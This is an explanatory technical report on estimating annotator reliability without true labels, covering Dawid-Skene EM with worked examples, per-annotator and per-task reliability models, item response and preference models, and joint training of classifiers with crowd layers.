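# Estimating How Reliable Each Annotator Is on Each Task, and Training on Their Labels

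## Hidden true answers and the annotators who report them

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples, such as a comment marked toxic, a scan marked as showing a tumour, or an exam answer marked correct. The annotators who supply these labels may be paid crowd workers, specialists or, increasingly, other models, and some are right far more often than others. Projects therefore tend to collect several labels for each item, and then have to decide what to do when the labels conflict. They have no list of correct answers to check against, which is why they need annotators. Researchers call training a model under these conditions *learning from crowds*, and the narrower job of recovering the correct answers *label inference*.

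Statisticians worked on this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records, which contain measurement errors, and showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the patient's true response is unavailable. Their model is still the usual starting point.

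An *item* is one question, text or image to label. Its *true label* is the correct answer, which we assume exists and which stays hidden during training. An annotator's *accuracy* is the probability that they give the true label. A *task* is a group of items that share a label set, such as a dataset or a rating dimension like helpfulness.

The word "task" has three senses in these sources. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan et al., 2026) uses "annotation task" to mean a single item, as does the documentation for Crowd-Kit, Toloka's label-aggregation library. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev et al., 2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning language models on labels from annotators of unequal skill, uses "task" to mean a whole dataset. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) builds a network with a separate output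 layer, or prediction head, for each annotator, and treats each head as a task. A "multi-task" model may therefore cover several datasets, or one dataset and many annotators.

### Majority vote

Suppose three annotators, A, B and C, each mark the same five comments as toxic or fine. The labels are invented.

| Comment | A | B | C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toxic | toxic | fine | toxic |
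| 2 | toxic | fine | toxic | toxic |
| 3 | fine | fine | toxic | fine |
| 4 | fine | toxic | fine | fine |
| 5 | toxic | fine | fine | fine |

Majority vote gives each item the label that most of its annotators chose. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes it as the most commonly used baseline. Here it decides every comment by two votes to one, so the five results look equally reliable. A training set built from the last column also omits which annotator gave which label.

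Those names carried information. A sided with the majority on four comments out of five, and B and C did so on three each. If we treat these rates as accuracies, 0.8 for A and 0.6 for the others, and assume that toxic and fine comments are equally common and that the annotators err independently, we can estimate the probability that comment 5 is toxic. Only A labeled it toxic. A's label multiplies the odds of toxic by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the two opposing labels each multiply them by 0.4/0.6. The odds are therefore 1.78 to 1, a probability of 0.64, that the comment is toxic and the majority is wrong.

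Majority vote assumes that all annotators are equally able (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021, *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*). It also does badly when annotators are good at recognising different classes and when projects send different items to different people, both of which are common (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019, *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*). Davani and colleagues describe a consequence of the second. Two sentences may contain the same phrase, which one group of annotators finds offensive and another does not. If each sentence goes to a different group, the vote labels one hate speech and the other not. The model then has to learn from contradictory labels, even though each annotator may have been perfectly consistent.

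The calculation for comment 5 is somewhat circular, though, because it used accuracies based on agreement with the majority to overrule the majority. If comment 5 is toxic, A was right five times out of five and B and C only twice each, so the accuracies need revising. Dawid and Skene's method makes such revisions systematically.

### The Dawid-Skene model

The model is a recipe for how a table of labels could have come about. Write yᵢ for the hidden true label of item i and Lᵢⱼ for the label that annotator j gave it. There are two sets of unknown quantities:

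- π(k), the *class frequency*: the share of items whose true label is k.
- Cⱼ(k, l), the *confusion matrix* of annotator j: the probability that j answers l when the true label is k.

In the model, each item's true label is first drawn according to π. Each annotator's answer is then drawn from the row of their confusion matrix for that true label. With K classes, each matrix has K rows that each sum to one, so it has K(K−1) free parameters, which is two for a yes-or-no question and 90 for ten classes.

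An annotator's confusion matrix is more informative than their accuracy. Accuracy is the sum over k of π(k)·Cⱼ(k, k), so it depends on the mix of items as well as on the annotator. An annotator who recognises 90% of fine comments and 50% of toxic ones has an accuracy of 0.86 when one comment in ten is toxic and 0.70 when half are.

One of the recipe's two assumptions is that an annotator's behaviour is constant, meaning that their chance of error depends on the item only through its true label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. A Dawid-Skene confusion matrix represents only the stable tendencies.

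The other assumption is *conditional independence*, which means that once the true label is known, one annotator's errors don't help predict another's. Two competent annotators will still agree often, because both are responding to the same truth, but they must not share a tendency to make mistakes on the same items. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely, and two annotators who are each right 90% of the time give the same answer. The odds that they are right are 81 to 1 if their errors are independent, but only 9 to 1 if they always make the same mistakes, because the second label then adds no information. Ibrahim and colleagues call the assumption debatable but note that the model has proved very useful in practice.

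Under these assumptions the probability of the labels on one item is a sum over the possible true labels, since any of them might have produced what the annotators said:

P(labels on item i) = Σₖ π(k) · Πⱼ Cⱼ(k, Lᵢⱼ)

The product includes only the annotators who labelled the item, so the formula needs no change when annotators skip items. Multiplying over all items gives the likelihood of the whole table. Fitting the model means finding the class frequencies and confusion matrices that maximize this likelihood.

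If those quantities were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability that item i's true class is k as the k-th term of the sum divided by the whole sum. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* works through a case with two classes, where 20% of items belong to class 1 and 80% to class 2. The first two annotators answer 1 and the third answers 2.

| Annotator | Answer | Probability of that answer if truth is 1 | Probability of that answer if truth is 2 |
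|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Third | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The term for class 1 is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and for class 2 it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The majority answer, class 1, therefore has a probability of only 0.11. The class frequencies explain only part of this. With equal frequencies, class 2 would still have a probability of about 0.66, because the third annotator's answer is eight times as likely under class 2, while the other two answers together are only about four times as likely under class 1.

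An annotator who answers 1 nine times out of ten, whatever the truth, contributes the same factor to both terms. These factors cancel, so this kind of careless annotator does not distort the result once the matrix is known. By the same arithmetic, an annotator with a strong bias can have low accuracy and still be useful. As an extreme case, Passonneau and Carpenter point out that someone who is always wrong on a yes-or-no question provides as much information as someone who is always right. They add that the model cannot separate truth from lies if too many annotators are like that.

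### Expectation-maximisation

In practice, nobody knows the matrices. We could estimate them by counting if we knew the true labels, and Bayes' rule would give the labels if we knew the matrices. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between these two estimates. It keeps a probability qᵢ(k) that item i has true label k, and proceeds as follows.

1. **Start.** Set the qᵢ(k) to a first guess, commonly the majority vote.
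2. **M-step (maximisation).** Treat the qᵢ(k) as fractional counts. The class frequency π(k) is the average of qᵢ(k) over all items. The entry Cⱼ(k, l) is the sum of qᵢ(k) over the items to which j gave label l, divided by the sum of qᵢ(k) over all the items j labelled.
3. **E-step (expectation).** Recompute every qᵢ(k) by Bayes' rule with the new estimates: multiply π(k) by the matching entry for each annotator, then rescale so that the probabilities for the item sum to one.
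4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood hardly changes. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which applies the method to labels from two language models, stops at a change below one millionth or after 100 rounds.

No round of EM lowers the likelihood, but the likelihood can have several peaks, and EM finds only one near its starting point. Which annotators labelled which items determines whether the highest peak is unique and whether it is at the true values.

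The five comments are enough for one full round. Majority vote makes comments 1 and 2 toxic and the rest fine, so q(toxic) starts at 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The M-step is then just counting. Toxic comments make up 2/5 of the total. A called both toxic, while B and C each called one toxic. Of the three that count as fine, each annotator called one toxic.

| Annotator | Says toxic when truth is toxic | Says toxic when truth is fine |
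|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Now the E-step. On comment 5 A said toxic, B and C fine:

- toxic: 0.4 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.100
- fine: 0.6 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.089

So q(toxic) = 0.100 / 0.189 = 0.53, and a single round has narrowly overturned the majority. On comment 1 the toxic term is again 0.100 and the fine term is 0.6 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.044, which gives q(toxic) = 0.69. Comment 2 gives the same result, with B and C exchanged. On comments 3 and 4 A said fine, and the new table gives A zero probability of saying fine about a toxic comment, so q(toxic) is exactly 0.

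Three more rounds move the estimate for comment 5 to 0.68, 0.73 and then 0.75. Dawid and Skene called EM "slow but sure", and it is slow here. After many more rounds, the estimates approach a solution in which A never errs, and B and C are more likely to label a comment toxic when it is fine than when it is toxic.

That solution isn't credible, because it fits seven free numbers to fifteen labels. The zero in A's matrix is based on two comments, and it is permanent, because no later round can change it once q(toxic) is 0 for both comments that A called fine. The standard fix is smoothing, which adds a small count to every cell before dividing. Passonneau and Carpenter add a fraction of a count, and the GitHub study adds more to the diagonal than elsewhere, on the assumption that annotators are usually right. With half a count added to each cell of the three confusion matrices, comment 5 ends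 the first round at 0.49 instead of 0.53 and keeps its majority label.

### What the model gains over voting

On real data, Dawid-Skene's gains over majority vote range from large to none. Wullschleger and colleagues compared the two methods on six datasets for which experts had confirmed the true labels. They scored both by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's members that a method finds with the share of its finds that are correct. The spread in the table is the ± figure they report around mean annotator accuracy.

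| Dataset | Labels per item | Spread of annotator accuracy (points) | Majority vote F1 | Dawid-Skene F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGenres (music clips) | 4.2 | 24.4 | 0.694 | 0.771 |
| SentimentPolarity (film reviews) | 5.6 | 17.2 | 0.889 | 0.915 |
| Dopanim (look-alike animals) | 5.0 | 14.6 | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another) | 10 | 12.4 | 0.917 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR10N (small photographs) | 3 | 6.2 | 0.912 | 0.908 |
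| CIFAR10H (small photographs) | 51 | 5.7 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The differences on RTE and CIFAR10H are within sampling error. Elsewhere, the model's gain over a vote tends to be larger where annotators differ more. On CIFAR10N the model does slightly worse than a vote. Each annotator there gave about 200 labels for estimating 90 free parameters, but a shortage of labels may not be the reason, because annotators on MusicGenres gave only about 67 each for the same 90 parameters and the gain is largest there. Six datasets are too few to settle what determines the gain.

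MusicGenres is also the only one of the six datasets where voting did worse than the average annotator. Voting got 69.7% of labels right, while the annotators' mean accuracy was 73.3%. That mean weights every annotator equally, regardless of how many labels they gave, so a few inaccurate annotators who labeled a lot could produce the gap.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

After fitting, two different things remain in doubt, and it is easy to confuse them.

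*Label uncertainty* is uncertainty about which answer is correct for an item, given the annotators' labels, and is expressed by the probabilities qᵢ(k). The 0.53 for comment 5 means that the evidence barely favours toxic. It does not mean that 53% of people would find the comment toxic, because the model assumes that each item has one right answer and treats every other answer as an error. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that this assumption makes Dawid-Skene collapse the spread of opinion that some training methods are designed to preserve.

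*Reliability uncertainty* is uncertainty about how accurate an annotator is. It exists even when the true labels are known. An annotator who gets 80 of 100 items with known labels right has an estimated accuracy of 0.80, with a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.88 by the usual formula (Passonneau and Carpenter give a slightly narrower one, 0.74 to 0.86). For an annotator who gets 8 of 10 right, the estimate is also 0.80, but the interval is about 0.49 to 0.94 by Wilson's formula for small samples. The uncertainty is greater still when the true labels are themselves estimates. Basic EM returns a single best value for each entry of a confusion matrix, with no interval. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) instead puts a probability distribution over the error rates and updates it with the data.

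For a single new item, this second kind of doubt can be ignored if the annotators' reliabilities are uncertain independently of one another, because the probability of each answer then depends only on the average value of each matrix entry. The doubt does matter across many items. Suppose an annotator's accuracy is either 0.6 or 1.0, with equal chances. Each of their labels is right with probability 0.8, the same as for an annotator known to have an accuracy of 0.8. But 100 labels from the known annotator contain about 20 errors, give or take 4, whereas 100 labels from the uncertain one contain either about 40 errors or none. Item-by-item probabilities therefore don't show the risk of training a model on the uncertain annotator's labels.

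Training losses differ in how much of this they take in. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for one item is

−Σₖ tᵢ(k) · log p(k | item i)

where p is the model's prediction and t the target. With majority labels the target is 1 for the winning class and 0 for the rest, and the loss reflects neither kind of uncertainty. According to Ghiasvand and colleagues, most fine-tuning pipelines for language models work this way and treat all annotations as equally reliable. Setting t equal to the q from Dawid-Skene, a *soft label*, brings in label uncertainty. It also makes training less sensitive to accidents of fitting: the change in smoothing that moved comment 5 from 0.53 to 0.49 reverses a hard label completely but shifts a soft one by only 0.04.

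The training loss usually doesn't account for uncertainty about an annotator's reliability. Ghiasvand and colleagues learn reliability together with the language model, but as one number for each annotator on each dataset. Wullschleger and colleagues fit a full distribution for each annotator's ability, but replace it with a point estimate when they compute the label probabilities. With unsmoothed maximum-likelihood estimates, an annotator with a perfect record on two items gets the same weight as one with a perfect record on two thousand.

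## Ways to describe reliability by annotator and by task

Dawid and Skene gave each annotator one confusion matrix and used it for everything that annotator labelled. Some models use fewer parameters per annotator, sometimes a single number, and others use more, such as a separate matrix for every task. A model with more parameters can describe more kinds of behaviour, but it has fewer labels from which to estimate each parameter.

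Suppose 50 annotators rate chatbot answers on six dimensions, such as helpfulness and politeness. Each dimension is a task, and all six tasks use the same five classes. Each annotator gives 100 labels per task, so the project has 30,000 labels.

| Description | Free values | Labels per free value |
|---|---|---|
| One number per annotator | 50 | 600 |
| Reliability matrix of rank 2 | about 112 | about 270 |
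| Reliability matrix, every cell free | 50 × 6 = 300 | 100 |
| One confusion matrix per annotator | 50 × 20 = 1,000 | 30 |
| One confusion matrix per annotator and task | 50 × 6 × 20 = 6,000 | 5 |

The last column is an average, and the values that describe rare classes get far fewer labels than that.

### One number per annotator

The single number is usually the annotator's accuracy, a. These models typically divide the remaining probability, 1 − a, equally among the K−1 wrong classes. This can separate careful annotators from careless ones. But it cannot represent someone who calls nearly everything toxic, because single-number methods assume the same accuracy whatever the true label is, as Chen, Feng and Zhang (2025) point out in *Understanding the Essence*. It also cannot represent someone who is excellent on one task and poor on another.

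Some models use a mixture weight instead. Ghiasvand and colleagues treat each label as coming from the model's own prediction with weight w and from a uniform random guess otherwise. They also describe this weight as the probability that the annotator's label matches the truth, but the two quantities differ. Suppose the model's prediction is correct. The annotator then gives the true label on a share w of items and guesses on the rest, and a guess is right one time in K:

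a = w + (1 − w)/K

Multiplying by K gives Ka = (K − 1)w + 1, and so

w = (Ka − 1)/(K − 1)

The simulated annotators of Ghiasvand and colleagues have accuracies of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, on datasets with two to five answer choices. These are the corresponding weights:

| Accuracy | Weight, K = 2 | Weight, K = 4 | Weight, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.375 |
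| 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.125 |

An accuracy of 0.5 is chance level on a yes-or-no question but well above chance when there are five options. An accuracy of 0.1 is below chance in all three columns, so its weight is negative. The lowest possible weight is −1/(K − 1), which an annotator gets by never being right.

Ghiasvand and colleagues compute the weight with a sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Their model therefore cannot represent annotators who do worse than chance, and can at most ignore their labels. With two classes this loses a lot of information, since a label from someone who is right 10% of the time makes the chosen class nine times less likely relative to the other. With five classes and errors spread evenly over the other classes, the factor is only 2.25.

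The choice of scale also matters when one number covers tasks with different label sets. A weight of 0.8 means an accuracy of 0.9 with two classes and 0.84 with five, so assuming a constant weight across tasks is different from assuming constant accuracy.

### One confusion matrix per annotator

A confusion matrix can represent an annotator's reluctance to use the harshest class, or a habit of mixing up two neighbouring classes. In *Label Curation Using Agentic AI*, Ghosh, Divaaniaazar and colleagues (2026) fit a confusion matrix to each of several AI models that label images and videos. They call it a "reliability matrix", but this report uses that term for the table of annotators by tasks.

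Using one matrix for several tasks requires the tasks to share the same classes. It also averages an annotator's errors across the tasks. If an annotator confuses two classes only on politeness, the fitted matrix will understate that confusion on politeness and overstate it on the other five dimensions.

Chen and colleagues warn that these matrices become unreliable when annotators label few items or some classes are rare. One of their datasets has 100 items, five classes, 38 annotators and 1,000 labels. Each annotator's matrix has 20 free values to estimate from about 26 labels, only two or three of which are for items in the rarest class. Dawid-Skene still got 41% of the items right, compared with 35% for majority vote, but four more elaborate versions of it got only 33% to 38%.

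The number of free values is only a rough guide to how much data a model needs, though. Ghosh and colleagues had four AI models sort 1,000 photographs into 101 kinds of food. Each model's confusion matrix has 10,100 free values, about ten times the number of labels the model supplied, but the method still classified 82.7% of the photographs correctly, compared with 76.9% for majority vote. Most of those values probably describe mistakes that never happen, such as labeling soup as cake. The algorithm also starts by assuming that every annotator is right at some fixed rate, so it does not have to infer from the labels that the annotators are competent.

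### One number per annotator and task

The reliability matrix has a row for each annotator and a column for each task. It can represent specialists, such as someone who is right 90% of the time on medical questions and 60% on legal ones. It doesn't record which wrong answers an annotator gives. Ghiasvand and colleagues learn every cell separately, so an annotator's excellent record on five tasks doesn't affect their estimated reliability on a sixth.

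A low-rank version links the cells. It gives each annotator and each task a short list of r numbers, and obtains the value of a cell by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. With r = 2, the example needs 50 × 2 + 6 × 2 = 112 numbers. (Strictly it is 108, because one can mix the two factors in ways that leave every cell unchanged.)

Rank 1 is too restrictive for specialists. *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* (2023) describes a model of this kind, in which a cell is the annotator's accuracy multiplied by the easiness of the task. The ratio between two annotators must then be the same in every column. Take a second annotator with the opposite strengths:

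| | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second annotator | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The ratio is 1.5 for medical questions and 0.67 for legal ones, so no rank-1 matrix fits the table, but a rank-2 matrix reproduces it exactly. More specialities can require a higher rank. In *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing* (2021), reliability depends on the annotator's type and the task's type, so the rank can be as high as the number of types.

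### One confusion matrix per annotator and task

Separate confusion matrices for each cell can represent an annotator who is harsh about politeness and lenient about helpfulness. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators*, estimate such matrices afresh for each new task. They use a neural network to turn items into lists of numbers, and train it beforehand on related tasks with known true labels. This network carries over between tasks, but nothing about the annotators does. They smooth every cell with an added count to keep the estimates stable.

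These confusion matrices are imprecise when an annotator has labeled few items. If an annotator gives 100 labels on a task with five equally common classes, each row is estimated from about 20 labels. An entry of 0.8 then has a standard error of about 0.09, even if the true labels are known. A reliability matrix has a single accuracy for each annotator and task, so an accuracy of 0.8 is estimated from all 100 labels and has a standard error of 0.04.

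### Reliability that varies with the item

All the descriptions so far assume that, within a task, an annotator is equally reliable on every item with the same true label. *Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2010) dropped that assumption. The fuller journal version, *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise* (2013), gives the example of radiologists, who have trouble with blurry images, some more than others.

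For yes-or-no questions, Yan and colleagues make annotator j's accuracy a function of the item's features x:

aⱼ(x) = σ(uⱼ·x + gⱼ)

Here uⱼ holds one weight per feature and gⱼ is a constant. With these accuracies, the annotator's label multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by exp(uⱼ·x + gⱼ). A's label always multiplied the odds by 4 in the five-comment example, but in this model the factor varies by item and can drop below 1 where the annotator tends to be wrong.

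Yan and colleagues tested the idea on four public datasets. They grouped each dataset's items into five clusters and simulated five labellers, each of whom was always right on one cluster and wrong 35% of the time on the others. If the clusters are equally large, every labeller has an overall accuracy of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.72. A model with one number per annotator would weight all five equally, which amounts to a majority vote. The item-dependent models, trained on these labels, reached an area under the ROC curve of around 0.9 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while the labellers scored around 0.6. The simulation favours these models, because the clusters were formed from the same features the models use to predict accuracy.

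The number of values needed grows with the number of features. One of the four datasets has 34 features, so each annotator needs 35 values. With the 768 features that the smallest version of the language model GPT-2 produces for a text, 50 annotators would need 38,450 values. In the formula, reliability can also only rise steadily in one direction. If text length is the feature, the formula cannot describe someone who does well on medium-length texts and badly on both short and long ones. Yan and colleagues mention more local functions as an option they had not explored.

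*Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues, 2019) replaced the logistic formula with a neural network and allowed more than two classes. The network takes the item and the annotator's identity and returns the probability that the annotator is "reliable" on that item. A reliable annotator gives the true label, and an unreliable one picks a class uniformly at random. The output is a mixture weight for each item, although Li and colleagues too describe it as the probability of a correct label.

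The distinction affects how to read their simulations. Their "adversarial" annotator gives a wrong label 80% of the time, so its accuracy is 0.2. This corresponds to a weight of −0.6 on their two-class data and 0 on their five-class data. If the wrong labels are evenly spread, the adversary in the five-class case behaves just like someone guessing at random.

They also simulated "narrow experts", who always label one class of question correctly. On other classes, they give the correct label with probability 0.65 and a random one otherwise. In one dataset, only 86 of 5,452 questions are about abbreviations, so the expert on abbreviations has an overall weight of 0.656, nearly the same as the 0.65 of an annotator with no speciality. An overall score would not show this expertise, but an ordinary confusion matrix would, because the speciality is a class. The clusters of Yan and colleagues are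 a stronger argument for item-dependent reliability, because they need not match the classes.

A network this flexible is hard to train from scratch, so Li and colleagues first train it to predict whether each annotator agrees with labels from a simpler method, such as majority vote or Dawid-Skene. Any mistakes in those labels affect the network's initial weights.

### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing tests, offers a cheaper way to let accuracy vary between items. Instead of features, each item gets a few numbers of its own. Wullschleger and colleagues fitted three standard versions without access to the true labels. In all of them annotator j has an ability θⱼ and item i a difficulty bᵢ:

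- One-parameter model: P(correct) = σ(θⱼ − bᵢ)
- Two-parameter model: P(correct) = σ(αᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))
- Three-parameter model: P(correct) = cᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)·σ(αᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))

The *discrimination* αᵢ sets how sharply an item separates strong annotators from weak ones. The *guessing* parameter cᵢ is the success rate of someone with no ability. Fixing cᵢ at 1/K turns the three-parameter formula into the earlier conversion between accuracy and mixture weight, with the sigmoid term as the weight. Like that conversion, it cannot represent accuracy below chance.

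These formulas give only the chance of a correct answer. For more than two classes, Wullschleger and colleagues either divide the errors equally among the wrong classes or add class-specific abilities and a table of typical errors for each annotator. The second option has as many free parameters per annotator as a Dawid-Skene matrix, plus the item parameters. It clearly did better than equal division on the dataset of look-alike animals. Item response models had the best F1 on four of the six datasets, by small margins.

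To check the fitted parameters, Wullschleger and colleagues fitted each model twice, with and without the true labels, and correlated the two sets of estimates. The ability estimates were nearly the same both ways except on CIFAR10N, a photograph dataset with only three labels per image. The difficulty and discrimination estimates agreed less, and the guessing estimates agreed least. A high correlation shows that the model gives similar estimates without the true labels, but it doesn't show that the model describes the annotators well.

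Item difficulty cannot represent expertise that varies by task. A harder item lowers every annotator's chance of labeling it correctly, but because discrimination is positive, the stronger annotator is still more likely to be right on every item. Yan and colleagues' five specialists do not fit any of the three models, because each specialist is best on only some items.

### Ratings

Five-point ratings have an order, which a confusion matrix ignores. The *graded response model* uses it. Each item has a hidden quality θ, and annotator j gives a rating of at least k with probability

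P(rating ≥ k) = σ(αⱼ(θ − bⱼₖ))

The discrimination αⱼ now describes the annotator, and measures how closely their ratings follow quality. The thresholds bⱼₖ set how good an item must be to earn each rating. Suppose two annotators have equal discriminations, but one's thresholds are all 1 higher than the other's. The harsher annotator then rates an item of quality 1 the same way the other rates an item of quality 0. A plain accuracy score would count that harshness as error, although it is easy to correct for.

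With five rating levels, each annotator needs one discrimination parameter and four thresholds per task. For the 50 annotators and six tasks, that is 1,500 values instead of 6,000. Ahn (2026) takes advantage of this reduction in *AGORA* for language models that act as judges. The model makes sense only if the classes have a real order, so it could not be used for classes such as kinds of animal.

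Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a simpler model from the tradition of the statistician Georg Rasch. It gives each rater a severity parameter but no discrimination parameter, so it corrects for harshness but cannot mark a rater as noisy. This is a serious omission for someone who wants to know whose labels to trust. Rasch's followers leave out discrimination on purpose, because they want comparisons between items not to depend on who did the rating. When the model fits poorly, they treat that as a finding about the raters or the questions, whereas most statisticians would add parameters.

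Sachdeva and Boudol applied the model to nine language models that rated social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. On the question about violence, the language models' ratings agreed well (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the fitted thresholds, which agreement does not measure, were out of order, meaning that a stronger answer did not consistently require a more hateful comment.

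### Preferences between two responses

Developers of language models often ask annotators which of two responses is better, and train a *reward model* to give higher scores to the preferred ones. The usual Bradley-Terry model says that response A beats response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the hidden reward. To allow for differences between annotators, researchers multiply the gap by a *rationality parameter* βⱼ:

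P(annotator j prefers A) = σ(βⱼ(r_A − r_B))

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let β range from −1 for an adversary through 0 for a spammer to 1 for a perfect annotator. Even a perfect annotator in this sense chooses the worse response 12% of the time when the rewards differ by 2, and 45% of the time when they differ by 0.2. β therefore measures rationality rather than accuracy, which varies from pair to pair for the same annotator.

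Only the product of β and the reward gap affects the probabilities. Doubling every reward and halving every β changes no prediction, so no amount of preference data can determine their scale. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by convention. After each round of fitting, they rescale the rewards to a fixed spread and adjust every β to compensate. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) shows that the discrimination parameter for ratings has the same ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), in which the noise depends on the response and not on the annotator, removes the ambiguity by adding data on the probability that a response clears each of two fixed quality thresholds.

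The rescaling doesn't change the ratio between two annotators' β values. Suppose two annotators judge the same pair many times, and one picks the better response 88% of the time and the other 62%. Their log-odds are about 2 and 0.5, so the first annotator's β is about four times the second's, whatever the reward gap is. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) proves that such estimates are on a common scale as long as the annotators compare the same pair. If they compared different pairs, the first annotator might have reached 88% only because the choice was easier. An earlier paper, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), avoids the problem by assuming that every β is known in advance.

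Crowd-BT, an older model that Shejole and colleagues use as a comparison, describes a different kind of unreliability. Its annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and its reverse otherwise. This is again equivalent to mixing the Bradley-Terry model with a random guess, where the Bradley-Terry model has weight 2q − 1, which is negative when q is below 0.5. An annotator with q = 0.8 gets about 20% of comparisons wrong even when one response is far better, as a careless person might. Under the rationality model, errors vanish as the gap grows, which fits someone who pays attention but judges imprecisely. Because errors persist on easy pairs in Crowd-BT, those pairs can be used to estimate q separately from the scale of the rewards. When all the pairs are close, q and the scale are nearly impossible to separate here too.

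A single β has the same weakness as a single accuracy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the same person may be reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others, and describe extensions in which rationality depends on the type of prompt or the annotator's background. Because β trades off against the scale of the rewards, comparing it across tasks needs care. If all the tasks share one reward function, there is a single scale to fix, and one annotator's values are comparable across tasks. If each task has its own rewards, as helpfulness and politeness would, each column of the rationality table has its own arbitrary scale. Giving the rewards the same spread in every task does not make the columns comparable, because a task whose responses are all of similar quality will then give everyone a low β, however good their judgement.

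## Training a model while learning whom to trust

Projects have to estimate annotators' reliability without true labels, however they describe it, and they usually need a trained model as well. *crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) divides the available methods into two groups. Two-stage methods first aggregate each item's labels, for example by majority vote or Dawid-Skene, and then train an ordinary model on the results. One-stage, or joint, methods fit the model and the annotators' reliabilities together, directly from the individual labels.

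Two-stage pipelines are simple because the training code needs no information about annotators. But the usual aggregation methods use only the table of labels, not the content of the items. Suppose two annotators with equally good records disagree about a comment. Dawid-Skene can use little besides the class frequencies to choose between their labels. A classifier trained on thousands of other comments might detect that this one closely resembles comments that nearly everyone called toxic. Joint training uses that resemblance as evidence of the true label, and therefore of which annotator made the mistake.

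### From EM to joint training

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, made this change to the Dawid-Skene model by replacing the class frequency π(k) with a classifier's prediction for the item. For a yes-or-no question, the E-step then becomes

log-odds of "yes" = classifier's log-odds + Σⱼ log [P(j's answer | yes) / P(j's answer | no)]

The classifier acts like one more annotator who has labelled every item. The M-step re-estimates the annotators' error rates as before, and also retrains the classifier on the current soft labels.

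To compare joint training with a two-stage pipeline, Raykar and colleagues used 2,115 mammogram regions whose true labels were known from biopsy. They simulated five radiologists, two good and three poor. The jointly trained classifier reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.905, against 0.884 for the same kind of classifier trained on soft labels from a separate aggregation step. Joint training improved the recovered labels more, from 0.921 to 0.972. The simulated radiologists made errors in the way the method assumes, which helps both versions. On 75 breast MRI lesions labeled by four real radiologists, the joint method scored 0.879, against 0.828 for majority vote and 0.909 for training on the biopsy results.

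A two-stage method can also estimate the label noise instead of aggregating the labels. In *When Annotators Disagree*, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues estimate a confusion matrix from the rate at which annotators agree, then use it to make training more robust to errors. Their method assumes that all annotators share one symmetric matrix, so it cannot model one annotator as more reliable than another.

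Herde and colleagues benchmarked 13 methods on 35 variants of five crowd-labelled datasets, and training on majority votes consistently ranked last. The order of the other methods depended on how the researchers set hyperparameters such as the learning rate. On one dataset of news articles, a joint method rose from ninth place with default settings to first after tuning. A small advantage over an untuned older method is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better.

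### Confusion matrices as an output layer

EM is awkward with neural networks because every M-step involves training the network. Rodrigues and Pereira (2017) explain in *Deep Learning from Crowds* that updating the reliabilities after every small batch leaves too little evidence for each update, while training the network to convergence between updates is very slow. They found that one update per pass through the data usually worked, but the best schedule varied between datasets.

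"Deep Learning from Crowds" (Rodrigues and Pereira, 2018) proposed adding a "crowd layer" to the network, with one matrix per annotator. Each matrix turns the network's ordinary output, a probability for each class, into a prediction of the label that annotator will give. The loss compares this prediction with the label the annotator gave, and standard gradient descent trains the matrices and the network together. After training, the crowd layer is removed and the network's ordinary output is used for predictions.

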